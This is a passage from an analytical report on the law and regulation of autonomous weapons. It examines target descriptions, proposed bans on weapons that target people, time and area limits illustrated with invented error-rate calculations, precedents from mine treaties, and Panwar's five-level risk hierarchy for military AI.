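| Parameterised | Enemy tanks in a given area during a set period | That enemy tanks in that area are lawful targets | Which objects are enemy tanks and which to strike first |
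| Open-ended | Everything that adds to the enemy's fighting power | The general aim | What counts as a target |

Panwar accepts explicit and parameterised target descriptions if the weapon will strike only what the user intended. An order to attack any enemy tank anywhere in enemy territory may be technically feasible, but Panwar thinks no responsible state should give a machine so much leeway. In the last row, the weapon would in effect write its own target list. Panwar expected this to require artificial general intelligence, but a much cruder system could attempt it badly, for instance by treating patterns of movement as evidence of military value.

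Sari's analysis of the duty to verify targets shows which tasks pass from people to the weapon. Attackers must gather information, assess its reliability, decide the target's legal status and confirm that this target is the one they will hit. With an explicit description, people can do almost all of this before launch. With a parameterised description, they can decide that tanks as a class are lawful targets, but the weapon collects the evidence about each object and matches it to the class. An open-ended description leaves the legal judgement to the weapon too.

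Sari disagrees with the ICRC, arguing that users cannot complete the duty to verify at activation, because it applies to the particular object under attack and they do not yet know which object that will be. If Sari is right, strict limits at activation are not enough when the target is defined by a parameterised description, and either a person must check each target later or the machine must do part of the verification.

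A broad target description also leads to more errors. If the software mistakes 1% of civilian excavators for tanks, an order that covers ten excavators will produce an average of 0.1 false matches, while one that covers a region with 5,000 excavators will produce 50.

Narrowing the target description reduces risk much less when the target is a person. A drone that searches for one named commander by face might be less likely to attack a bystander than one that searches for anyone in uniform. But the commander would still match the description after surrendering, when an attack would be unlawful. A scheme therefore needs to record the kind of target separately from the breadth of the description.

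### Should states ban weapons that target people?

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 civil society organisations, want a treaty to ban AWS that target people. Most governments have already accepted such a ban for one simple autonomous weapon, the anti-personnel mine, although the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty.

Governments' views on newer weapons are harder to establish, because their declared positions often concern a treaty as a whole. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters midway through a UN conference in November 2026. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), American and Russian opposition prevented agreement on a mandate. A government's position on a treaty doesn't show what it thinks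 about targeting people. In September, Human Rights Watch was still urging states to extend the draft text's prohibitions to weapons that target people, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

#### Recognising soldiers and surrender

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes a detailed legal case against blanket bans. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and in wars between regular armies they usually wear uniforms that software can recognise. The law protects those who clearly express an intention to surrender, so an attacker does not have to guess at unexpressed intentions. The article maintains that machines can reliably detect actions such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some systems already do so.

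This answers the claim that machines could never recognise surrender, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguous cases that worry the ICRC. A uniform is also an imperfect guide, since military medics and chaplains may wear one but are protected from attack. In civil wars, fighters may have no uniform. The article suggests that weapons could then hold fire until someone uses a weapon in the fighting. This rule would spare many lookouts and couriers who are lawful targets, but it could still endanger a civilian who was shooting at looters.

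The article also argues that autonomous weapons should not face a stricter standard than other remote weapons. A pilot strafing a trench often cannot see who is wounded, and the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. The comparison works for a weapon that attacks from far away, but a small drone hovering a few metres from a soldier is more like an infantryman, who would be expected to notice raised hands.

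#### Could machines spare more civilians?

Critics of a ban also argue that it could lead to more civilian deaths. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city with five to ten civilians inside, and assumes that the target is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. The article concludes that if these are the only options, the law requires the attacker to use the drone.

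The conclusion depends partly on what counts as an attack. The article treats the whole operation as one attack on the command centre, which makes the dead civilians incidental harm, just as they would be with the bomb. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a person as a separate attack. On that view, the drone's shooting of a cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and a favourable total for the whole operation does not make that attack lawful.

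Unlike the bomb, the drone also gives the soldiers time to surrender, because it moves from room to room. Those who drop their weapons will still be in uniform, so the drone would need to recognise surrender as well as uniforms. The attacker might also have a third option, such as a remotely controlled drone. The ICRC argues that the rule of precautions may require the attacker to use a weapon that allows human intervention if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

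The example still shows that an autonomous weapon could sometimes do less harm than the realistic alternative. An ICRC advocacy paper counters that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason to distrust promises of humane warfare, but whole wars have too many causes to show how one weapon compares with another. Panwar adds that autonomy can protect an army's own soldiers, whose lives are as precious as those of civilians. A ban would give up that benefit in some operations.

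#### Existing law and a new ban

The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the existing rule of distinction does not prohibit all these weapons, whereas the ICRC wants a new rule. States have restricted weapons before without finding every possible use unlawful, so a ban could be wise even if the article is right about existing law.

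The ICRC cites several treaties that protect people more strongly than objects. A 1997 treaty bans mines designed to be triggered by a person but not anti-vehicle mines. Other treaties ban blinding lasers and the use against people of bullets that explode in the body. The mine ban is the closest precedent for limiting autonomous weapons that target people because it responds to indiscriminate harm. The bans on lasers and bullets mainly concern cruel injuries, and a bullet from an autonomous weapon need not cause a worse wound than one fired by a soldier.

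Sources also disagree about when states should agree on rules. The host of Duke University's Lawfire blog, introducing Cox's *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban* (2021), warns that by the time states agree on rules for a technology, it may have developed so far that the original concerns no longer apply. The ICRC draws the opposite lesson from the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, which succeeded because states agreed on them before anyone had fielded the weapons. It may already be late to do the same for autonomous weapons. According to a 2021 UN report cited by Panwar, a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, autonomously hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020.

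#### Dignity and the Martens Clause

Supporters of a ban also object to the way these weapons kill, however accurate they are. The ICRC argues that letting machines make life-and-death decisions diminishes the user's moral agency and the dignity of the person attacked. Some critics base a legal argument on the Martens Clause, a recurring provision in the law of armed conflict that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no existing rule applies. The ICRC's position paper does not use this clause in its legal case for a ban.

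Panwar doubts the moral argument because a person always writes the target description, so the machine never chooses whom to kill. This reasoning is convincing when the description is explicit, but less so when the order is to attack anyone in enemy uniform in a forest, because the user has chosen a kind of person without knowing who will die. Panwar still supports a ban, citing the rule of distinction and the spirit of the Martens Clause.

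An artillery shell cannot recognise its victims as people either, so those who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity have to explain why being killed by one is worse. One possible answer is that a gunner chooses a particular place and time to strike. Better accuracy figures cannot settle whether that difference justifies a ban, because that is a moral question.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI warns that a weapon could obey IHL perfectly and still attack people whom a soldier might spare. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, so a soldier may choose to spare an enemy who poses no threat. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target it finds would have no such discretion. Commanders could program in some restraint, but only for situations they had foreseen.

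Article 36, a British non-profit, asks in its policy note *Autonomy in weapons systems* (2019) how measures to reduce mistakes might affect people's protection in the long run. For example, an army could tell civilians to wear a beacon that its drones recognise. This might make mistakes rarer, but civilians without beacons might start to seem like legitimate targets, even though the law protects them too.

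#### People inside vehicles

A ban on targeting people would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with its crew inside, which seems arbitrary if the aim is to save soldiers' lives. Richard Moyes of Article 36 says the ban draws a moral line against systems that sense people and reduce them to objects, and that other rules should cover vehicles and buildings with people inside.

The distinction also has a practical basis, because a tank's status as a military objective is far less likely to change than that of a soldier on foot. But a warship can still signal surrender by lowering its flag, and a weapon that recognises only the ship's shape will miss the signal. Attacks on crewed vehicles therefore need stricter controls than attacks on missiles, even if the ban does not cover them.

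There is a strong case for putting weapons that target people in the top risk tier when the weapons search for a class of people, because their users cannot know who will trigger a strike or what that person will be doing. The case is weaker for a brief attack on a closed building whose occupants are known. A ban would forbid both, so its supporters have to accept that it may occasionally rule out the less harmful weapon. A ban would also not be enough by itself. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for one but stresses that it would leave many other urgent concerns about autonomous weapons systems unresolved.

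### Why "lethal or non-lethal" is a different division

Stop Killer Robots' *Regulating autonomy* (2021) sorts weapons by whether their target profiles represent people. This division concerns what triggers a strike. "Lethal or non-lethal" concerns what happens afterwards, and the two can combine in four ways:

| | Likely to kill people | Unlikely to kill people |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by an object | Torpedo that seeks crewed warships | Gun that shoots down missiles |
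| Triggered by a person | Drone that shoots at people in uniform | Laser that automatically blinds soldiers |

Panwar's scheme conflates the two divisions. The text gives the type of target only two values, lethal and non-lethal, and equates non-lethal with anti-materiel (aimed at objects). The summary table adds a third, human targeting. Panwar does not count a weapon that attacks crewed tanks as human targeting, so one assessor might call it non-lethal because it is aimed at an object, while another might call it lethal because it will probably kill the crew. Panwar expects anti-materiel weapons to cause human casualties only in exceptional circumstances, which is reasonable for a missile interceptor but not for a weapon that sinks warships.

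The merged category would also wrongly rate blinding lasers as lower risk because they are non-lethal, although states have banned them because of what they do to people. Panwar also overlooks civilian property in claiming that only lethal weapons pose a risk under IHL. A weapon that destroyed empty houses might violate the rule of distinction without killing anyone.

A scheme can avoid these errors by separately recording what triggers a weapon and what harm it is likely to do to people and civilian objects. Assessors would then record that an object triggers the anti-radar munition but that the munition could kill the radar's crew, and they would have no reason to treat it like a gun that shoots down missiles.

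## How do duration and place of use raise or lower the risk?

The anti-radar munition becomes more dangerous the longer it flies and the more crowded the area below it. Each object its sensor examines is another chance for a mistake, and the information the commander used to approve the attack gets older as the flight continues. Commanders can't improve a weapon's software on the day of an attack, but they can shorten its flight or send it to a less crowded area.

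### What changes between activation and strike

Suppose the radar truck is in an empty field when the crew launches the munition, but two hours later it has moved next to a school where lessons have begun. The commander's assessment, correct at launch, is wrong by the time the munition strikes, even though the software has not failed.

The ICRC bases much of its case for time limits on this problem. It holds users responsible for judging every possible strike when they activate a weapon, so they have more to foresee when the weapon operates for longer, over a larger area or in a fast-moving situation. The ICRC concludes that users can manage this assessment only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

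Users have to allow only for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable. The crew over the open sea does not have to foresee a yacht that a storm has blown far off course, but the crew over the town should expect the school day to start. Many cases fall between these two, and the ICRC does not set a number of minutes or hours after which changes stop being foreseeable.

The military value of a target can also change. Suppose the crew launches its munitions to suppress enemy radars while bombers fly past. The ICRC accepts that the attackers may then judge the value of each strike in light of the whole air attack, but insists that the attack must be a finite event with defined limits. Once the bombers are home, destroying the same radar may bring little advantage while the danger to the school is as great as before, so a strike that was proportionate earlier could now be excessive.

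The rule of precautions also requires attackers to keep their information up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. In the ICRC's view, neither advance instructions nor a built-in shut-off is enough to meet this duty. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous weapons widen the gap in time, distance and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. Limits on duration and area narrow the gaps in time and distance but don't help a user who misunderstands how the weapon works.

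### Sea, air, desert and city

The place of use determines how many civilians are near a strike and how many objects the sensor will detect that could fool the software, such as a civilian transmitter whose signal resembles a military radar's. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002), a paper from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, compares a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert with a search for a command van around a highway intersection. The munition would attack far fewer false targets in the desert, where fewer objects resemble a missile launcher.

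| Place | What lowers the risk | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Few people, and warships that differ from most merchant ships | Shipping lanes, fishing boats, and weapons that drift |
| Air | Missiles with distinctive speeds and courses | Airliners, friendly aircraft, and debris that falls on people below |
| Open desert | Few vehicles or buildings | Refugees, aid convoys, and dust or heat that disturbs sensors |
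| City | Very little, except inside a closed military site | Crowds, look-alikes, blocked signals, and shared power and water supplies |

These are only tendencies. A busy strait can be more dangerous than a village whose residents have left, so a scheme should account for the actual conditions and not just whether the weapon is over land or water.

A strike in a city can also cause harm well beyond the place it hits. If a munition hits a radar and cuts a nearby power line, the pumps that supply a district with water may stop. The ICRC counts such indirect harm in the proportionality assessment if the attacker could reasonably foresee it, however far away or long afterwards it occurs. A commander therefore needs to know more about the surroundings to judge a strike in a city than to judge the same strike in a desert.

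Place also affects duration, because duration is the time until the next human decision. Over open water, a supervisor with a good radio link may review the situation every few minutes. Among tall buildings or under enemy jamming, the link may fail, turning what the commander planned as a series of short, supervised periods into one long unsupervised period. The weapon's behaviour when the link fails therefore matters as much as the planned time limit.

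A weapon moved to a place where its developers did not test it may encounter more objects that look like targets. It may also be more likely to mistake each one for a target, because recognition software often makes more mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much these differences can matter. The figures below are invented for illustration and don't describe a real munition.

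Expected wrongful triggers = look-alikes met per hour × chance of misidentifying each × hours

A wrongful trigger is a moment when the software mistakes a look-alike for a target. Over the sea, suppose the munition meets one look-alike every ten hours, misidentifies 1% of them and flies for 20 minutes:

0.1 × 0.01 × 1/3 = about 0.0003

Over the town, it meets 60 look-alikes an hour and flies for six hours:

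60 × 0.01 × 6 = 3.6

The town figure is 10,800 times as high because the town has 600 times as many look-alikes per hour and the flight lasts 18 times as long.

A munition that explodes on its first strike can't make 3.6 wrongful strikes, so the more useful figure is the chance of at least one wrongful trigger. Over the town, the munition meets 360 look-alikes and has a 99% chance of correctly rejecting each. The chance of rejecting all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 360 times, which is about 2.7%. Jacques uses a standard approximation, in which the chance of no false attack is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of wrongful triggers. This gives almost the same answer:

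Chance of a wrongful strike = 1 − e^(−3.6) = about 97%

Changing one or two of the figures shows what each limit achieves:

| Use | Expected wrongful triggers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Sea, 20 minutes | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| Sea, six hours | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Sea, 20 minutes, 5% error rate | 0.0017 | 0.2% |
| Town, six hours | 3.6 | 97% |
| Town, three hours | 1.8 | 83% |
| Town, 20 minutes | 0.2 | 18% |
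| Town, six hours, a quarter of the area | 0.9 | 59% |
| Town, 20 minutes, a quarter of the area | 0.05 | 5% |
| Town, 20 minutes, 5% error rate | 1 | 63% |

Halving the flight over the town to three hours barely lowers the risk, and a wrongful strike remains very likely. A much shorter flight lowers it substantially, and combining that with a smaller area brings the chance of a wrongful strike down to 5%. Over the sea, even software that is five times worse causes few mistakes because there is so little there that could trigger one.

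A single time limit would not suit every place. On the same figures, a commander who accepted a 1% chance of a wrongful strike could let the munition fly for about ten hours over the sea but only about one minute over the town.

The result for the town depends on several assumptions:

- The munition finds no real target first. Suppose instead that it passes an enemy radar every two hours on average and recognises 90% of them. Jacques's formula for areas that contain both real and false targets then puts the chance of a wrongful strike at 57%, because the munition often hits a real radar before it makes a mistake.
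- Each look-alike is a new and independent chance of error. If the munition kept passing the same 60 transmitters and always classified each one in the same way, the chance would be about 45%, however long it flew. Traffic and newly switched-on transmitters would push the figure back up.
- The rates stay constant. In practice, a town has more active transmitters at some hours than at others, and an enemy can add decoys.

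The calculation, like the error bound from testing, leaves out harm to civilians near a real radar, so a low figure alone does not make an attack acceptable.

### Limits on area and the number of strikes

The longer a weapon keeps moving, the larger the area it searches. That area equals the width of the strip its sensor covers multiplied by its speed and flight time. A munition that flies at 100 km an hour and scans a strip 1 km wide searches 100 square kilometres in an hour and 600 in six hours.

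Limits on area and time reduce different risks when a weapon circles over the same ground. If the crew confines that munition to 20 square kilometres, it can pass over the whole area five times an hour. The area limit keeps it away from transmitters elsewhere, but cars and people can still enter the area while it circles, and only a time limit restricts how many do.

Limiting the number of strikes reduces the risk from weapons that can fire repeatedly. Over the town, a reusable weapon with the same error rate would make an average of 3.6 wrongful strikes in six hours. If it had to stop after one strike and wait for a person, the average would fall to 0.97. The limit would prevent most of the repeated harm, but the first strike would be just as likely to be wrong.

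Commanders can also get around a limit on each weapon by launching more weapons. Ten single-use munitions could make ten wrongful strikes, so the limit has to cover the whole operation. The munitions' errors may not be independent. Jacques expects munitions that follow the same path in the same direction to make many of the same mistakes, and recommends sending them along different paths or from different directions.

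The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the number of engagements as well as the duration and area of use. It cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent. That convention exempts weapons that scatter smaller munitions from its ban only if they carry fewer than ten. Each smaller munition must be able to detect and engage a single target object and must have electronic mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation.

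### How mine law limits time and place

Mines are autonomous weapons in the sense that they select their victims without further human intervention, and states have been writing time limits for them since 1907. Russia and Japan laid thousands of naval mines during their war of 1904–05, and these damaged merchant ships both during the war and after it. According to Chatham House, the leading naval powers then wanted a ban, especially on unanchored mines, while emerging naval powers wanted to keep mines for blockades and to slow pursuers.

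The resulting compromise was Hague Convention VIII of 1907. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes as soon as they miss. The hour starts when control ends rather than when the crew lays the mine. An equivalent rule for the loitering munition would start a countdown when its radio link failed, however much of its planned flight remained.

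The convention had large gaps. States whose mines did not meet the standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules also applied only if every state fighting in the war was a party, a condition that has never strictly held in any war since. *Mine Warfare and International Law* (Levie, 1972) finds that the mining campaigns of both world wars amply showed that the 1907 controls were inadequate.

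#### Timers and fences on land

Much more precise limits appear in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, which belongs to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It covers landmines and booby-traps but not anti-ship mines. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, it sets two requirements:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
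- Each mine must have a backup that makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain live after 30 days and up to ten after 120 days. The protocol sets a permitted failure rate for each deadline, and a rule for newer weapons would need to do the same. If the 20-minute shut-off on the munition over the town fails one time in ten, leaving the munition to fly for the full six hours, the chance of a wrongful strike rises from 18% to 26%.

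Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same requirements unless the army controls the area around them. To do so, it must mark the perimeter, have military personnel monitor the area, and keep civilians out with fences or other means. It must also clear the mines before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties. Some mines that spray fragments in one direction do not need the marked and fenced perimeter for up to 72 hours if they are right next to the unit that laid them and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out.

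The protocol thus allows long-lived mines inside a guarded fence but requires short-lived ones outside it. This is close to a conditional tier, in which the permitted duration depends on how well the user controls the area. But if enemy action forces an army out, its duties to guard and clear the area lapse until it regains control. Long-lived mines may then stay active and unguarded while civilians return. This weakness would also matter for newer weapons.

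Anti-vehicle mines have looser rules. Those scattered by aircraft or artillery need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", along with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. When diplomats discussed stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines in 2006, how long a mine could stay active was among the most controversial points.

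#### Have states complied?

It is hard to tell how well states have complied. The United Nations' list of parties and declarations, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, shows 107 parties, including China, India, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. China postponed compliance with the self-destruction and self-deactivation rules for its older mines, and Belarus did so for mines laid by hand. The protocol allowed such delays for at most nine years after it entered into force, so they had to end by December 2007. It relies on annual reports, consultations and national prosecutions, and does not provide for international inspectors to test whether 90% of a state's mines destroy themselves on time.

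Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports extensive use of anti-personnel mines by Russia and Myanmar. Russia is a party to Amended Protocol II, but using mines does not in itself breach it. To show a breach, an investigator would have to establish which types Russia used, whether they had working timers, and whether soldiers had fenced and guarded the mined areas. The consequences are easier to see. ReliefWeb's *Landmines* (2026) estimates that about 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, more than a fifth of the country, are at risk of contamination, and warns that clearance can take decades.

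At sea, even the legal position is uncertain. In *International Law on Naval Mines*, Plotnikov (2025) finds no good evidence that Russia is a party to the 1907 convention and cannot settle whether Ukraine is, but argues that the convention reflects customary principles that bind both states anyway. Since 2022, loose mines have drifted through the Black Sea. An Estonian cargo ship sank near Odesa in March 2022, allegedly after a drifting mine hit it, and a mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper that September. Russia and Ukraine have blamed each other. Investigators would need to know who laid the mines and whether the mines were built to become harmless after breaking loose, and Plotnikov expects that the investigation may have to wait until the war ends.

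Most states decided that timers and fences did not protect people well enough from anti-personnel mines. The ICRC traces the change from the first CCW protocol on mines in 1980, through the stricter rules of 1996, to the complete ban of 1997. But Landmine Monitor reported in 2025 that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were withdrawing from the ban and that Ukraine was trying to suspend it, which the treaty does not allow during a war.

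The history of mines supports time and place limits more for weapons that attack objects than for weapons that attack people. States continued to allow anti-vehicle mines under restrictions but largely gave up trying to make anti-personnel mines safe through such limits. Mines are an imperfect comparison for newer weapons, because a mine can stay in the ground for decades while a loitering munition runs out of fuel within hours. However, even a few minutes of use can be dangerous in a crowded town.

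### How armed forces use autonomous weapons now

Armed forces already use most autonomous weapons other than mines within fairly narrow limits. According to the ICRC, the typical targets are incoming projectiles, military radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

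A ship's close-in gun fits this pattern well. It covers a small area around the ship and is switched on only when its operators expect an attack. The crew can also see much of what the gun's sensors detect. A military that already operates this way would lose little if a treaty required the same limits for its defensive weapons.

The ICRC warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they attack with them. It points to the development of swarms, the rapid integration of AI into targeting, and "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions. Unlike a defensive gun, which fires at threats that come to it, an offensive weapon searches territory that the enemy controls, where its user can't put up a fence or tell civilians to leave. The ICRC supports its warning with reports on particular weapons and military investment, not a count of deployments,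 so its evidence shows the direction of change better than its extent.

### Do time and area limits cost too much?

The main military objection to a time limit is that a loitering munition is valuable because it can wait. Radar crews may switch off their equipment when they expect an attack. If they know that the munition shuts down after 20 minutes, they can wait that long before switching the radar back on. But the radar can't guide missiles while it is off, so a short flight may still be enough if the munition only has to protect passing aircraft. The limit is a greater drawback when the munition is meant to destroy the radar.

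Sending munitions that search a wide area into crowded places can waste them as well as endanger civilians, because a munition that dives into a civilian transmitter can't be used again. Armies therefore have their own reason to avoid wrongful strikes. Jacques considers the rate of false attacks the most critical factor in the success of these munitions. In one of Jacques's examples, a munition searches 50 square kilometres for a single target. According to the formula in the paper, it has about a 50% chance of destroying the target if the false attack rate is one per 100 square kilometres, but only a 13% chance if the rate is one per ten square kilometres.

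In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) modelled a munition that searches for one target among an average of 25 false ones. Lowering the software's threshold for declaring a target catches more real targets but also causes more false attacks. At the threshold that gave the best chance of attacking the real target, the munition attacked it 53.5% of the time and attacked a false one 31.8% of the time. When they capped false attacks at 20%, the chance of attacking the real target fell only to 48.3%.

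Their formulas can also show the effect of a shorter flight. If the designer keeps the original setting but halves the flight, the munition attacks the real target about 31% of the time and a false one about 23% of the time. In this model, making the software more cautious reduces mistakes with a much smaller loss of attacks on the real target than shortening the flight does. But the model assumes that the targets do not move and that the designers know how often the software makes mistakes. It also leaves out the main reason for a time limit, which is that the situation on the ground may change.

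Kish and colleagues also found that, when the software's setting could vary and false attacks were not capped, the best strategy was to become less selective as the flight went on. They call this tactic "go for broke", and it makes sense because an expendable munition is worth nothing once its flight ends. But it adds to the risk of long flights, because the weapon would be least selective when the commander's information was oldest. With a cap on false attacks, varying the setting improved the chance of attacking the real target by at most 3.4%, so an army would give up little by keeping the setting fixed.

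Another objection is that conditions can change after any fixed limit is set. Refugees may enter the area five minutes into a 20-minute flight, or an important radar may appear just outside the boundary. Limits therefore work best with supervision. A supervisor could stop the attack when the refugees arrived, or approve a new area after checking who was in it. The ICRC wants users to be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon. If a weapon doesn't allow this, the ICRC wants it to destroy or neutralise itself.

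A time limit also doesn't have to end the flight. A six-hour flight could be split into eighteen 20-minute periods, each with a fresh approval. This reduces the risk only if the person approving each period has new information and is willing to refuse. If that person approved all eighteen automatically, a flight over the town would still produce an expected 3.6 wrongful triggers.

Renewals create a military weakness, because an enemy could disable the weapon by jamming the link that carries the approvals. The 1907 convention dealt with a similar problem by letting unanchored mines stay active for up to an hour after their user lost control of them. In the worked example, letting the weapon operate for an hour without the link would add only about a 0.1% chance of a wrongful strike over the sea, but 45% over the town. A weapon that could operate for a while without a link at sea might therefore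 have to shut down at once over a town.

The ICRC would go further and confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present, however short the weapon's flight. Critics could object that this would encourage an enemy to hide radars in towns. An army could still attack those radars with a weapon that a person aims, subject to the ordinary laws of war. The drawback is that this might put its pilots in more danger.

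Regulators would also have to decide how to express the limits. A time limit in minutes is easy to understand, but a single limit for every place would be too generous for a town or too strict for the open sea. A limit on the chance of a wrongful strike would suit both better, but it would depend on an estimate of how many look-alikes the weapon will encounter, and a commander who wants to launch could set that estimate too low. A practical rule could set a maximum time for each kind of place and require a shorter one when the estimated risk is still too high. Manufacturers could build the longest permitted time into the weapon, and inspectors could check it before use.

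## How does the five-level hierarchy sort weapons?

Ravi Panwar, a retired lieutenant general in the Indian Army, has made one of the most detailed proposals for military risk tiers. His Risk Hierarchy, published in 2024 in the book *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, has three levels for weapons and two for decision support systems. Assessors choose a weapon's level using five features, including how autonomous it is and whether it targets people. They do not consider how long or where the weapon will run, so the anti-radar munition gets the same level over the open sea as over the town.

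### Unofficial talks and the 2023 summit

Panwar drew up the original model, and experts from several countries refined it in Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks led by people outside government. Shanahan, who took part, writes that the group included people with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapon design and law. Panwar, Shanahan and three colleagues then presented the framework at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 (Government of the Netherlands, *About REAIM 2023*).

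DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes talks between American and Chinese experts that Shanahan has also joined. In the scenario for one exercise, a software error caused a weapon to hit another country's aircraft and kill the pilot. The participants quickly saw that neither side would believe the other's claim of an accident. A former US official told DefenseScoop that the exercise helped persuade the Chinese participants to go beyond broad principles. Discussing details was difficult too, and the official recalled the Americans' disbelief when a Chinese participant suggested a "75% safety level", perhaps as a joke.

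Panwar sees a similar problem in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats usually discuss all AI-enabled weapons as one category, which makes it hard to see exactly where they disagree. With separate classes, they could start with the least dangerous systems, where agreement should be easiest, and work upwards. The classes are also qualitative, so states could accept them without first agreeing on a tolerable error rate.

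### From 108 combinations to ten classes

Panwar's method has four steps: define the levels, group weapons into classes, assign each class to a level, and attach measures for reducing risk to each level. The grouping uses five parameters:

| Parameter | Possible values | Panwar's reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision loop | Platform-centric, network-centric, swarm | Mobile platforms are hard to control, networks are complex and swarms are unpredictable |
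| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, online learning | Less human control means more risk of unintended consequences |
| Type of target | Non-lethal, lethal, human targeting | IHL mainly protects people |
| Type of operation | Offensive, defensive | Defensive weapons mostly operate over their own side's territory |
| Destructive potential | Nuclear, non-nuclear | Nuclear weapons can never satisfy distinction or proportionality |

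A platform-centric weapon senses, decides and fires from a single vehicle, ship or aircraft. A network-centric weapon links sensors, decision nodes and launchers in different places. A semi-autonomous weapon needs a person to approve its attacks. Panwar counts a weapon as fully autonomous even if a supervisor can veto its strikes, because the supervisor would struggle to step in during a fast battle. A weapon counts as defensive only if an army cannot use it to attack.

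Multiplying the number of values gives the number of possible combinations:

3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108

Panwar reduces these to ten classes using rules of thumb that can let one value override the others. A fully autonomous weapon is High risk by default. It moves up to Unacceptable if it is nuclear, targets people or learns during use, and down to Medium if it is purely defensive.

| Level | Weapon class | Reason for the placement |
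|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous, with online learning | It can turn into something that nobody tested |
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous, targeting people | It would violate distinction and the spirit of the Martens Clause |
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous, nuclear | A malfunction would be catastrophic, and a human must be accountable for nuclear use |
| 2. High | Semi-autonomous, nuclear | Autonomous navigation is acceptable, but the destructive power is extreme |
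| 2. High | Armed swarms | Group behaviour is unpredictable, though developers may be able to keep it within tested bounds |
| 2. High | Fully autonomous, platform-centric | The weapon carries out all the critical functions itself |
| 2. High | Decision nodes of fully autonomous networks | The decision to release a weapon happens here |
| 3. Medium | Sensors and launchers of fully autonomous networks | They do not make the decision to fire |
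| 3. Medium | Fully autonomous, purely defensive | Harm to civilians is less likely |
| 3. Medium | Other semi-autonomous weapons | A person approves each attack |

If assessors always apply the strictest rule that fits, 60 of the 108 combinations are Unacceptable, the highest level. Online learning accounts for 36 of these, targeting people for another 12, and nuclear weapons for the remaining 12. Thirty combinations are High, 16 are Medium, and two could be either. Many combinations, such as a non-lethal nuclear weapon, match no real weapon, so the count is a poor guide to actual arsenals. Shanahan places almost all current AI-enabled weapons at the High and Medium levels.

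Panwar intended the classes not to overlap, but some do. Panwar's examples of purely defensive weapons include the SGR-A1, a stationary South Korean sentry robot. If such a sentry fired at people without approval, it would fit both a Medium class and an Unacceptable one. Panwar describes Medium as the level for weapons that the higher levels do not cover, which suggests that the sentry should be banned as Unacceptable. A state that guards its border with such sentries would have reason to classify them as Medium instead.

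Panwar wants to ban everything at the top level but acknowledges counter-arguments, including the view that automatic nuclear retaliation would be the ultimate deterrent. Even if states rejected all three proposed bans, Panwar would keep the level for future weapons.

Decision support systems occupy the two lowest levels, on the premise that any system that releases weapons is riskier than one that does not. Level 4, "Trust Requirements", covers critical systems, such as those that suggest attack options. Level 5 covers systems of negligible risk, such as logistics and maintenance software.

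The fourth step, attaching measures to the levels, is unfinished. Panwar proposes a ban for the highest level and voluntary codes of conduct for the lowest, and looks to a US directive and the EU's AI Act for ideas about the levels in between. Approval and review should become stricter as the risk rises, but Panwar does not specify how, so a company with a High risk weapon would not know which tests the weapon had to pass.

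### The trial on existing weapons

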